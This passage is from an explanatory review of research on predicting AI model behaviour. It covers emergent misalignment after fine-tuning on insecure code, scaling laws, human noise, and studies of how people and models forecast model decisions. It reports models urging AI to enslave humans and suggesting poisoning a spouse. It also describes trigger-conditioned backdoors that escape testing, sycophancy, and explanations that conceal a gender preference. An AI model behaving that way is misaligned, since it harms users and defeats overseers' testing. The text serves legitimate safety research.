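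Because of this low rating, the researchers asked the model harmless questions about other subjects. It replied that AI should enslave humans, and when a prompt said the user had had enough of their husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. The self-report was a useful warning, but the researchers couldn't predict from it what the model would say.

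Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to a post by Betley's colleague Owain Evans, quoted in *on emergent misalignment*, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The post gives no figures, and rating a result as surprising is not quite the same as forecasting it. But the survey is better evidence than comments from people who called the result obvious after reading it.

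The effect depends on the stated reason for the request as well as the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security course. The effect also varies between models. Under the original set-up, GPT-4o mini hardly showed it, while *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) cites a rate of about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

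Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) soon reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. Training on about 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

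They say the result is surprising because we describe the training and its effects with different concepts. We would call the examples insecure code and the resulting behaviour generally evil, and nothing in the first description leads us to expect the second, though the two may be close together inside the network.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether this closeness can predict a model's answers after training. They averaged the activations that the training examples produced in a model before it was trained on them, then measured how far the activations for each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. After training, the model's answers to the nearer prompts tended to be more malicious. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data.

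This is a real improvement on the survey respondents, but the figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues report the best result from any layer of each network, and they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which hides much of the variation between single prompts. They also already knew that this kind of training could cause misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations recorded before the training could predict how well-behaved the answers would be afterwards.

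Small features of the training data make a large difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in reply length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different model grades the same answers, and that researchers still disagree about why the training generalises so broadly.

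The effects of more ordinary training changes are also hard to foresee. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 proposed changes to small machine-learning programs, such as averaging the output of two classifiers instead of using one. They asked five leading language models to predict each program's new score from its code, current score and proposed change. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right for 82 per cent of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the size of the effect. It did very well on classifying toxic comments and much worse on identifying dog breeds.

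### Bigger models

Developers can predict one result of training remarkably well, which is the average error on the next token. For a model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens, it roughly follows

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the error that would remain however large the model and its training text became. The other constants come from fitting the formula to smaller models. If α were 0.3, for example, using ten times as many weights would halve the error in the second term.

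Researchers call this a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that it holds even for models with four million weights, as long as the training settings are close to the best ones. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of settings for each model size, but with 256 combinations the law was accurate. They warn that small errors in the fit still grow when someone extends the curve to much larger models.

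We can't predict which tasks a model will be able to do from its average error alone. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", tasks on which small models all failed and larger ones suddenly succeeded. If every small model scores about zero, we can't foresee the jump from their scores. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had marked the answers.

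A task that requires ten correct tokens in a row illustrates the argument. If a model gets each token right half the time, it completes the task about 0.1 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per token, it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. The model's accuracy per token improves steadily, but its completion rate stays near zero and then rises suddenly. Someone who measured the accuracy of each token could have predicted that rise.

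Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could produce a completely different trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that on some tasks performance falls as models get larger, or falls at first and then improves. In their 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues conclude that choosing the measure carefully removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

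They do rely on other researchers' finding that two models that learned from the same text and have the same average error tend to have the same abilities, even when their designs differ. A developer can use this to apply what she knows about one model to another, but she can't use it to predict what the first model to reach a new level of error will be able to do.

### What repetition cannot settle

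Asking a model the same question 1,000 times is a good way to measure how chance affects its answer. We learn how often it gives each answer, and we can use the most common one to depend less on a single draw. But we learn nothing about how the model would respond to a question we haven't asked.

Betley's team trained some models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and those models gave malicious answers to other questions only when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know about the trigger could run 10,000 harmless prompts, find almost no malicious answers and report a tiny margin of error that would be valid only for prompts without the trigger.

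We have to change the input to learn the rule. If we test many wordings of a question, we can treat wording as another source of randomness and estimate the model's average accuracy. The estimate is good only if future users write prompts like the ones we tested, and someone trying to make the model misbehave will look for prompts we didn't test.

Mathematics sets some limits on prediction, but people often overstate what they imply for language models. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to essentially every interesting question about what programs compute. Both results concern programs that can use unlimited time and memory. A language model with fixed weights and maximum prompt and answer lengths always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle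 we could find out everything it would do by running it on all of them.

Trying every possible prompt is hopeless in practice, because the vocabulary of gpt-oss allows about 10⁵³⁰³ prompts of 1,000 tokens. The undecidability results don't rule out a shorter method for a particular model, and researchers can sometimes prove useful facts about particular programs. The results become more relevant if a model can run programs and save notes without limit, because there may then be no general way to tell whether it will ever finish.

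### Noise in human judgement

*Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021), describes how to measure the same kind of variation in people. In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same cases independently. In one audit at an insurance company, the premiums that two underwriters set for the same case typically differed by 55 per cent of their average, as they would if one quoted £10,000 and the other £17,600. The company's executives had expected about 10 per cent.

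The book also discusses a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 invented cases and chose a sentence for each. They all agreed on a prison term in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. The judges had only written summaries, and American sentencing rules have changed since then, so we can't tell from the study how much sentences vary today.

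Kahneman and colleagues divide this noise into two parts. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise arises because judges differ over particular cases, as when one is unusually hard on fraud and another on robbery. The parts combine as squares:

$$\text{total}^2 = \text{level}^2 + \text{pattern}^2$$

In the study, each part had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, which gives a total of about 3.4.

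People also vary from one occasion to another. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen asked software developers to estimate the time needed for the same tasks on two separate days, and the estimates differed by 71 per cent on average. The judges saw each case only once, so their pattern noise includes an unknown amount of this variation. If we could ask a judge about the same case many times without her remembering it, we could average out the effects of her mood. A consistent tendency to be hard on fraud would remain, and we would have to show her other cases to discover it.

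The judge therefore presents the same two problems as the model, but we can do much more about them with the model because we can run it a thousand times without earlier runs affecting later ones. The audits don't show whether people vary more than models, because nobody gave a model the same cases under the same conditions. The two kinds of variation are also hard to compare, since eighty different biographies of Feynman might contain almost the same facts, while a difference of 3.8 years in prison is a different decision.

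### Predicting what people choose

People's answers vary from one occasion to the next, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Suppose a woman would accept a particular bet 90 per cent of the time. If we offered it to her twice, her answers would agree 82 per cent of the time, and even someone who knew her perfectly could predict each answer correctly only 90 per cent of the time.

The most ambitious attempt at such predictions so far is probably Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested it on people whose records they had held back from training.

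Centaur's average error, measured in the same way as a language model's error in predicting the next token, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments. This means that Centaur gave the option a person actually chose a probability of roughly 64 per cent, and the specialised models gave it roughly 57 per cent. Centaur also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added an option. Some of the remaining error must come from people's own inconsistency, but we can't say how much without seeing people repeat the same choices.

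Critics doubt that Centaur decides as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and could produce reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some of its tasks or replaced them with misleading ones, and it often still predicted the original participants' choices well. A person given the misleading instructions would have answered differently. Centaur may partly have learned to continue patterns in the experimental records, which works as long as new experiments resemble the old ones.

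It still predicts people's choices successfully, but these objections question whether it has found the causes of those choices. Wang argues that accurate prediction doesn't show that it has. Wang also cites evidence that language models may treat people as more rational than they are. A model with this fault would be best at predicting people's sensible decisions and worst at predicting their mistakes, which are often what we most want to foresee.

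### Errors that copies share

An organisation can reduce noise by averaging several independent judgements. If the standard deviation between judges is 3.4 years, the average of four judges has a standard deviation of 1.7. More generally, if each judgement has a standard deviation of σ and any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* judgements has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

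With 100 independent judges, ρ is 0 and the figure falls from 3.4 years to 0.34. If ρ were 0.8, the figure would fall only to about 3.0 years, and adding more judges would barely change it.

Copies of one model are much closer to the second case. They have the same weights, so averaging their answers removes the variation due to sampling but leaves the mistakes the weights produce. People also share some errors, such as a prejudice common to a whole profession, and averaging won't remove those either. But it does partly cancel out each judge's personal harshness and odd preferences.

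Using models from several developers should help, though perhaps less than hoped. Thakur and colleagues found that largely the same kinds of rewording did the most damage across their eight models, which came from six developers. Shared errors do make a tester's work easier, because once she finds a phrase that one copy misreads, she knows what to expect from the rest. She would learn little about other judges from studying one.

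## Studies of people predicting AI and human decisions

Most people who supervise an AI system watch what it is doing and guess how things will turn out, as they would with a colleague. They can't run it a thousand times or fit a statistical model to its record. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tested how accurate these guesses are, and whether people can judge their own accuracy.

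### Guessing whether a spacecraft will land

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct comparison. In the study, 119 students played lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. After 30 practice rounds, the students watched recordings of 40 other landings, 20 flown by an AI and 20 by a trained human. Each recording stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, and the students guessed whether the landing would succeed. They could earn money for correct guesses but got no feedback. The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often.

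Some students could see on the screen who was flying, and others couldn't.

| Correct guesses | AI pilot | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, pilot identified | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, pilot identified | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, pilot not identified | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed landings, pilot not identified | 57.5% | 66.2% |

About 60 per cent of the recorded landings were successes. If we combine the first two rows in that proportion, students who knew whether the human or the AI was flying predicted about 68 per cent of the human's landings correctly and 59 per cent of the AI's. Someone who predicted success every time would have been right about 60 per cent of the time, though the students could not have known the success rate.

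Knowing whether the pilot was a person or an AI made no significant difference, probably because the difficulty came from how the AI flew. People often steadied the craft over the centre and then came down between the flags. The AI tended to fly outside the flags and then slide along the ground into the space between them. One of its successful landings might have looked like a miss halfway through. Students in both groups could see this manoeuvre, and they couldn't work out from the label "AI" how it would end.

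The students didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. They estimated that about 60 per cent of their guesses were right for each pilot, which was accurate for the AI but too low for the human. Students who were better at landing the craft themselves wrongly thought they were also better at predicting.

The AI was a small game-playing network that had learned by trial and error. A language model learns from human writing, so its habits may be more familiar to us. The experiment also had only one AI pilot and one human pilot. It shows that people find an unfamiliar strategy hard to predict, but a human who had discovered the sliding approach might have been just as hard to predict.

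### Rating, explaining and rating again

Although the students expected to predict both pilots equally well, people usually say that they understand human decision-makers better than algorithms. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested whether they really do. One of their experiments went as follows:

1. People read that a radiologist, or an algorithm, examines scans to diagnose osteoarthritis. They rated how well they understood the way the radiologist or algorithm does this, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).
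2. They tried to explain the process in detail.
3. They rated their understanding again.

People usually rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, because they discover that they can't explain as much as they thought. Psychologists call this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and had already found it for mechanical devices and public policies. Here the ratings fell further for the radiologist (1.06 points) than for the algorithm (0.51). In a similar experiment on predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, they also fell further for a judge (1.38 points) than for an algorithm (0.72).

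People might lower their second rating just because they were asked twice. In three other experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues avoided this by having some people rate their understanding before explaining and others only afterwards, with about 100 people in each group.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Before explaining | After explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing defendants | 3.96 | 3.03 |
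| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing job applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

After people tried to explain the decisions, the gap between how well they felt they understood the judge and the algorithm almost disappeared. They still felt they understood the recruiter better than the algorithm, by 0.8 points.

Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person would make it in much the same way. They tested this by discouraging people from comparing themselves with the human decision-maker. When they asked people to write about what made them different from a radiologist, ratings no longer fell significantly further for the radiologist than for the algorithm. The same happened with the judge when people had read that the task was very difficult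 and that ordinary people were bad at it. The fall of 1.38 points came from people who had read that the task was rather easy, which may have made them overconfident to begin with.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found a similar illusion about medical decisions in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, which reports five experiments with 2,699 participants. People felt they understood a human provider's decisions better than an algorithm's, and this made them less willing to use the algorithm. Brief explanations of how the algorithm worked increased their sense of understanding it and made them more willing to use it, but this sense might be as illusory as it was for the human provider.

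The ratings also don't measure how well people could predict a decision. Someone who can't explain how a judge weighs a criminal record might still correctly expect the judge to be harsher on a defendant with ten convictions than on one with none.

### Showing people the formula

Researchers can show people exactly how a very simple model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments that did this, with 3,800 participants who estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the one Morris and colleagues fitted to their renters' choices. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight properties. Some participants could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. All the versions gave the same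 prediction for almost every flat, so they differed mainly in how the researchers presented the model.

In the first two experiments, people who saw the model with two visible weights were best at guessing what price it would predict. People who saw eight weights did worst, even worse than those who saw none.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a large error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms the flat had, so its price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms was much too high. Participants who could see the weights, including the one for bathrooms, stayed closer to this price than those who couldn't.

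This is probably because the extra information distracted them from the flat itself. When the researchers pointed out that the flat was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. People who could see the weights also corrected errors better in an experiment where they estimated every price before being introduced to the model.

In these experiments, seeing two weights helped people predict the model's output but didn't help them notice when it was wrong. A supervisor needs to be able to do both. Language models have far too many weights for anyone to use them this way, so users have to judge the models mainly by their answers.

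### Guessing where a language model will fail

Someone who sees a model answer a chemistry question correctly may trust it more on biology, but probably not on Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such inferences, using questions from 79 tasks. People estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it.

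The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions, and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight real models. They scored each expectation with

$$s = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where *b* is the probability people give to a correct answer, and *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, α is 99, and a sensible person uses the model only when she is at least 99 per cent sure of it.

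With α at 1, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of a possible 1. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. GPT-4 then scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. The difference is small, and on average people would have given either model's wrong answers roughly a 60 per cent chance of being right. GPT-4's mistakes were no easier to foresee than Alpaca's, even though GPT-4 was the more capable model.

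In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) looked for the rule people use to predict how well AI and humans will perform. They measured how hard people found 414 problems from international school mathematics tests. Then 222 participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved a problem, and 911 others did the same for the August 2023 version of ChatGPT.

Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90 per cent of the problems that people found easiest and 65 per cent of the hardest. It solved about 82 per cent overall, and a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. Participants' average estimate was 80 per cent, so they knew roughly how often ChatGPT would fail but not which problems it would fail on. When they predicted people's performance, their estimates fell from 85 per cent for the easiest problems to 30 per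 cent for the hardest. These estimates were too low for easy problems and too high for hard ones, but they followed the actual decline in people's success as problems got harder.

This version of ChatGPT is old, and current models would probably solve nearly all of these problems. The mistake could still matter on harder tasks if a model's weaknesses differ from people's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that those abilities didn't.

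In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should do a task. The AI succeeded on 66 per cent of both easy and hard tasks, while people succeeded on 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard tasks. After 60 choices with feedback, 55 per cent of participants settled on this policy when the AI had a name and a humanlike style, and 73 per cent did when the researchers presented it as a black box. The results suggest that people may predict a system better when its presentation reminds them that it is opaque, but each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

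People can also underrate a model when they judge its mistakes by human standards. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real errors by a parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were very useful. Some errors were easier to understand than others, though other parents had rated them as equally useless. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. A person who gave the second answer would seem hopelessly confused. Of the parents who saw errors like that, 39 per cent chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more understandable errors.

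Users do somewhat better when they have written the chatbot's instructions themselves. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show traits such as respectfulness. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with measurements of the traits in the model's internal activations. But participants were too optimistic, and they underestimated sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. Measurements of activations are not direct evidence of how the chatbots would have behaved in conversation.

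It may be possible to teach people where a model fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, searched two sets of questions for sizable groups that a language model often got wrong. People who learned about these groups got better at predicting the model's errors. The combined accuracy of person and model showed no improvement, perhaps because a person who expects a mistake still needs to know the right answer.

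*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured how often people correct an error once they have seen the model's answer. The questions came from the entrance test for American law schools, and the model got 60 per cent of them right. People did best when they also read an explanation generated by a language model. They then agreed with 89.2 per cent of the model's correct answers and recovered from 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, which gave an overall accuracy of

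$$0.6 \times 0.892 + 0.4 \times 0.475 \approx 0.725$$

or 72.5 per cent. With the model's answer alone, they managed only 48.5 per cent, so they would have done better to copy it every time. Even with the explanation, more than half of the model's errors got past them.

Users also can't simply go by how confident a model sounds. Kejriwal (2026) reports in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of about 80 per cent, while people take it to mean about 65 per cent. Live Science's *The more that people use AI* describes an experiment in which 500 people answered law school test questions, half of them with ChatGPT's help. The ChatGPT users couldn't accurately assess how well they had done.

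### How much of the belief is earned

The belief that people are easier to understand than machines is partly an illusion and partly justified. In studies by Bonezzi and colleagues and by Cadario and colleagues, participants felt that they knew how a judge or doctor decides until they had to explain it. But Kandul and colleagues found that people really were better at predicting a human pilot than an AI, and the mathematics experiment suggests why. What we find difficult is a fairly good guide to what other people find difficult, but in that experiment it was almost no guide to where ChatGPT would fail.

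This complicates the double-standard argument, whose first premise is that opaque AI systems are no less transparent than people. The premise may be roughly right about how well we can explain decisions but wrong about how well we can predict them. Our advantage in predicting people probably isn't why we're confident that we understand them, though, because the students who watched the landings had that advantage and didn't notice it.

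## Forecasting a model's behaviour from its own words and its record

If a model's explanation of one answer is accurate, it should help us predict the model's answer to a similar question. Suppose a model rates a 45-year-old patient as unlikely to have heart disease, and its explanation gives his age as the main reason. We would expect a different answer for a 75-year-old with the same test results, and we can check by asking the model. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an observer can make such predictions, given the model's answer or explanation for the original question.

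### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They made 7,000 pairs of questions from seven sets of data, which covered subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas on the road. Every question had two possible answers. For heart disease, the test went as follows:

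1. The model under test read a description of a patient, said whether he had the disease, and explained its answer.
2. The researchers picked the record of another real patient who differed in at most two details, such as age and cholesterol.
3. A second language model, the predictor, saw the first question and answer and guessed what the model under test would say about the other patient. It guessed once with the explanation and once without.
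4. The model under test answered the second question, and the researchers compared its answer with the guesses.

They repeated this with five predictors and averaged the results. If *A* is the share of correct guesses, their measure, which they call normalized simulatability gain, is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they remove 30 per cent of the errors, a gain of 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Dividing by the original error rate makes the comparison fairer to models that are easy to predict, because if the predictors are already right 90 per cent of the time, even a perfect explanation can add only 10 percentage points.

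Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent. The gain also depended on the subject, averaging 43 per cent for diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear pattern.

Randomness accounts for part of the remaining error. Someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would still have missed some of its actual answers and scored a gain of 78 per cent. The gain from its explanations was 36 per cent, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

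Between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

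A preference for sparing women would explain both answers, but the model's explanation didn't mention one. We would need more cases to confirm that preference, but the stated principle was a bad guide to the second answer either way. Hiding prejudice doesn't seem to be the main cause of such misleading explanations. In the questions about income, changing a person's education or occupation made them more likely, but changing the person's sex, race or age did not. The models' explanations were apparently less accurate about how they used the most relevant facts.

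### Explanations written by another model

An explanation might help a predictor without containing any information that only the model has. If a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease, any competent doctor could suggest why, and might be right. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Average gain | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation |
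|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. Models that reason before answering could be drawing on their chain of thought, but the Gemma models don't reason first and still had a small advantage.

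The table also shows that roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of what the predictors learned could be inferred from the question and answer alone. The remaining tenth may not depend on information only the original model has either, because the substitute explanations here all came from models in other families. A closely related model, like those Song and colleagues used for comparison, might have explained the answer just as well.

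### People as readers

The readers in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 people as well. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, presented as a "robot's", and predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. If the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the second might be about a sports car. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

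Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a gain of only 0.05 by the formula above. There were about 700 predictions in each condition. If we treat them as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 percentage points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. But participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. They helped little when the second question changed a condition the explanation hadn't discussed. One participant noted that GPT-4 had written "if all conditions align", and couldn't tell whether it would give the same answer after a condition changed. Other participants relied on a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the second answer.

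Language models gained far more from the same kind of explanation than people did. Hong and Roth used two models as readers, and accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker one and about 15 for the stronger. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, so we can't assume that the gains Mayne and colleagues measured would carry over to a doctor or a loan officer. The human study was small, though, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

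### Models that predict their own answers

We can ask a model to predict its next answer instead of working it out ourselves from an explanation. In an example from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), Llama 2 rejected a candidate for a senior programming job. The researchers asked it to change at most five words of his CV so that its answer would become yes. It replaced his biology degree with one in computer science. When given the edited CV in a new conversation, it answered yes, as it had predicted.

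Success varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model could make edits like this reliably for film reviews but not for the other tasks in the study. Madsen and colleagues point out that success doesn't require self-knowledge. Most people would guess that a computing degree helps someone get a programming job, and a model that has learned how people judge CVs could guess that the degree would help in its own decisions too.

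Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked questions that are harder to answer from general knowledge. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". They then gave it the list in a separate conversation and checked whether its answer matched the prediction, as "Togo" would match "o". They also asked whether it would continue a series with an even number, and whether it would choose the more profitable of two business policies. The models had to reply without a chain of thought, so they couldn't write out "Togo" first and read off the letter.

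Models predicted their own behaviour poorly without training for the task. GPT-4o was right 32.6 per cent of the time, about as often as someone who always gave the most common answer to each type of question. Training it on facts about its own behaviour raised its accuracy to 49.4 per cent on sets of questions it hadn't trained on.

Researchers trained each model to predict its own behaviour and that of another model. After both were trained on the same examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's. GPT-4o was the more capable model overall, so Llama seemed to have information about itself that the examples didn't contain. When the researchers trained models further to change their behaviour, the models' predictions about themselves changed to match, without any new examples of correct predictions.

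A model might predict the second letter of its answer by first working out the answer internally. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation and suggest it as an explanation, but they did not test for it. It would explain why Llama predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o did, since GPT-4o might simulate its own next country, "Mali", instead of Llama's. It would also explain why the method failed for long outputs such as stories, which a model can't work out internally before it writes the first word.

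Song and colleagues object that the models needed special training before they showed much self-knowledge. Their point about comparing models that are too different also applies here. A near twin of Llama that would also have continued the list with "Togo" could have predicted Llama's second letter by simulating itself. Llama's advantage over GPT-4o shows that Llama had useful information GPT-4o lacked, but not that only Llama could have had it.

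### Forecasting how often

A company about to deploy a model usually wants to know more than how the model would respond to one prompt. It may want to know how often the model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer, and in which subjects. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can answer questions like this. They used nine evaluations and 12 models, three of which were versions of others with reasoning switched on. The evaluations covered bias, lying under pressure, breaking policies and exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, among other things.

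Each evaluation produced a set of measured rates. For sycophancy, these were how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects. The researchers then asked for predictions and calculated their correlation with the measured rates. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero, because its predictions couldn't distinguish the risky subjects from the safe ones. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give in.

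| Basis for predicting a model's rates | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its report on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its report on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its report on itself, with the exact questions shown | 0.24 |
| Its report on AI agents in general, with the exact questions shown | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports on themselves, with the exact questions shown | 0.35 |
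| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model predicted better when it saw the questions, but being asked about itself didn't improve its predictions. The small difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be chance. Each model's predictions also fitted the other models' behaviour almost as well as its own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were describing AI assistants in general, probably from what they had learned in training. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson found in the job-applicant experiment that readers' reports about their own judgements closely matched the guesses of people who hadn't seen the file.

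A record of a model's past behaviour helped an outside analyst more than it helped the model itself. Models that saw their own rates from other parts of an evaluation predicted their behaviour with a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same records.

### Noise ceilings

These correlations look low partly because the measured rates are themselves uncertain. If we test a model 20 times in one subject and it gives in six times, its true rate could well be 20 or 40 per cent instead of 30. Even a perfect forecaster who knew the true rates would not match the measured ones exactly. The highest correlation such a forecaster could expect is the noise ceiling. In a simple case it is

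$$c = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}}$$

where σ_true is how much the true rates vary between subjects and σ_noise is the typical error in measuring them. If both are 10 percentage points, the ceiling is 0.71, and a forecast with a correlation of 0.24 has reached about a third of it.

Blandfort and Pawar used simulation to estimate a ceiling on predictive performance for each model and evaluation, leaving out cases that were too noisy or varied too little. Typically, models that saw the exact questions reached 27 per cent of the ceiling when predicting themselves. Predictions based on the average behaviour of other models reached 69 per cent, so noisy measurements don't explain most of the failure of self-prediction.

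A model can also show self-knowledge only where its behaviour differs from that of other models. The researchers estimated that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in capability was specific to each model, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Even a model that knew itself well could show little self-knowledge there. On two evaluations of agents that had to follow policies, the figure was as high as about 97 per cent. When shown the opening of each task in these evaluations, models predicted their own behaviour slightly better if asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than if asked about agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But other models' reports on themselves predicted that behaviour at least about as well (0.24 and 0.21), so this is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

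### A flattering bias

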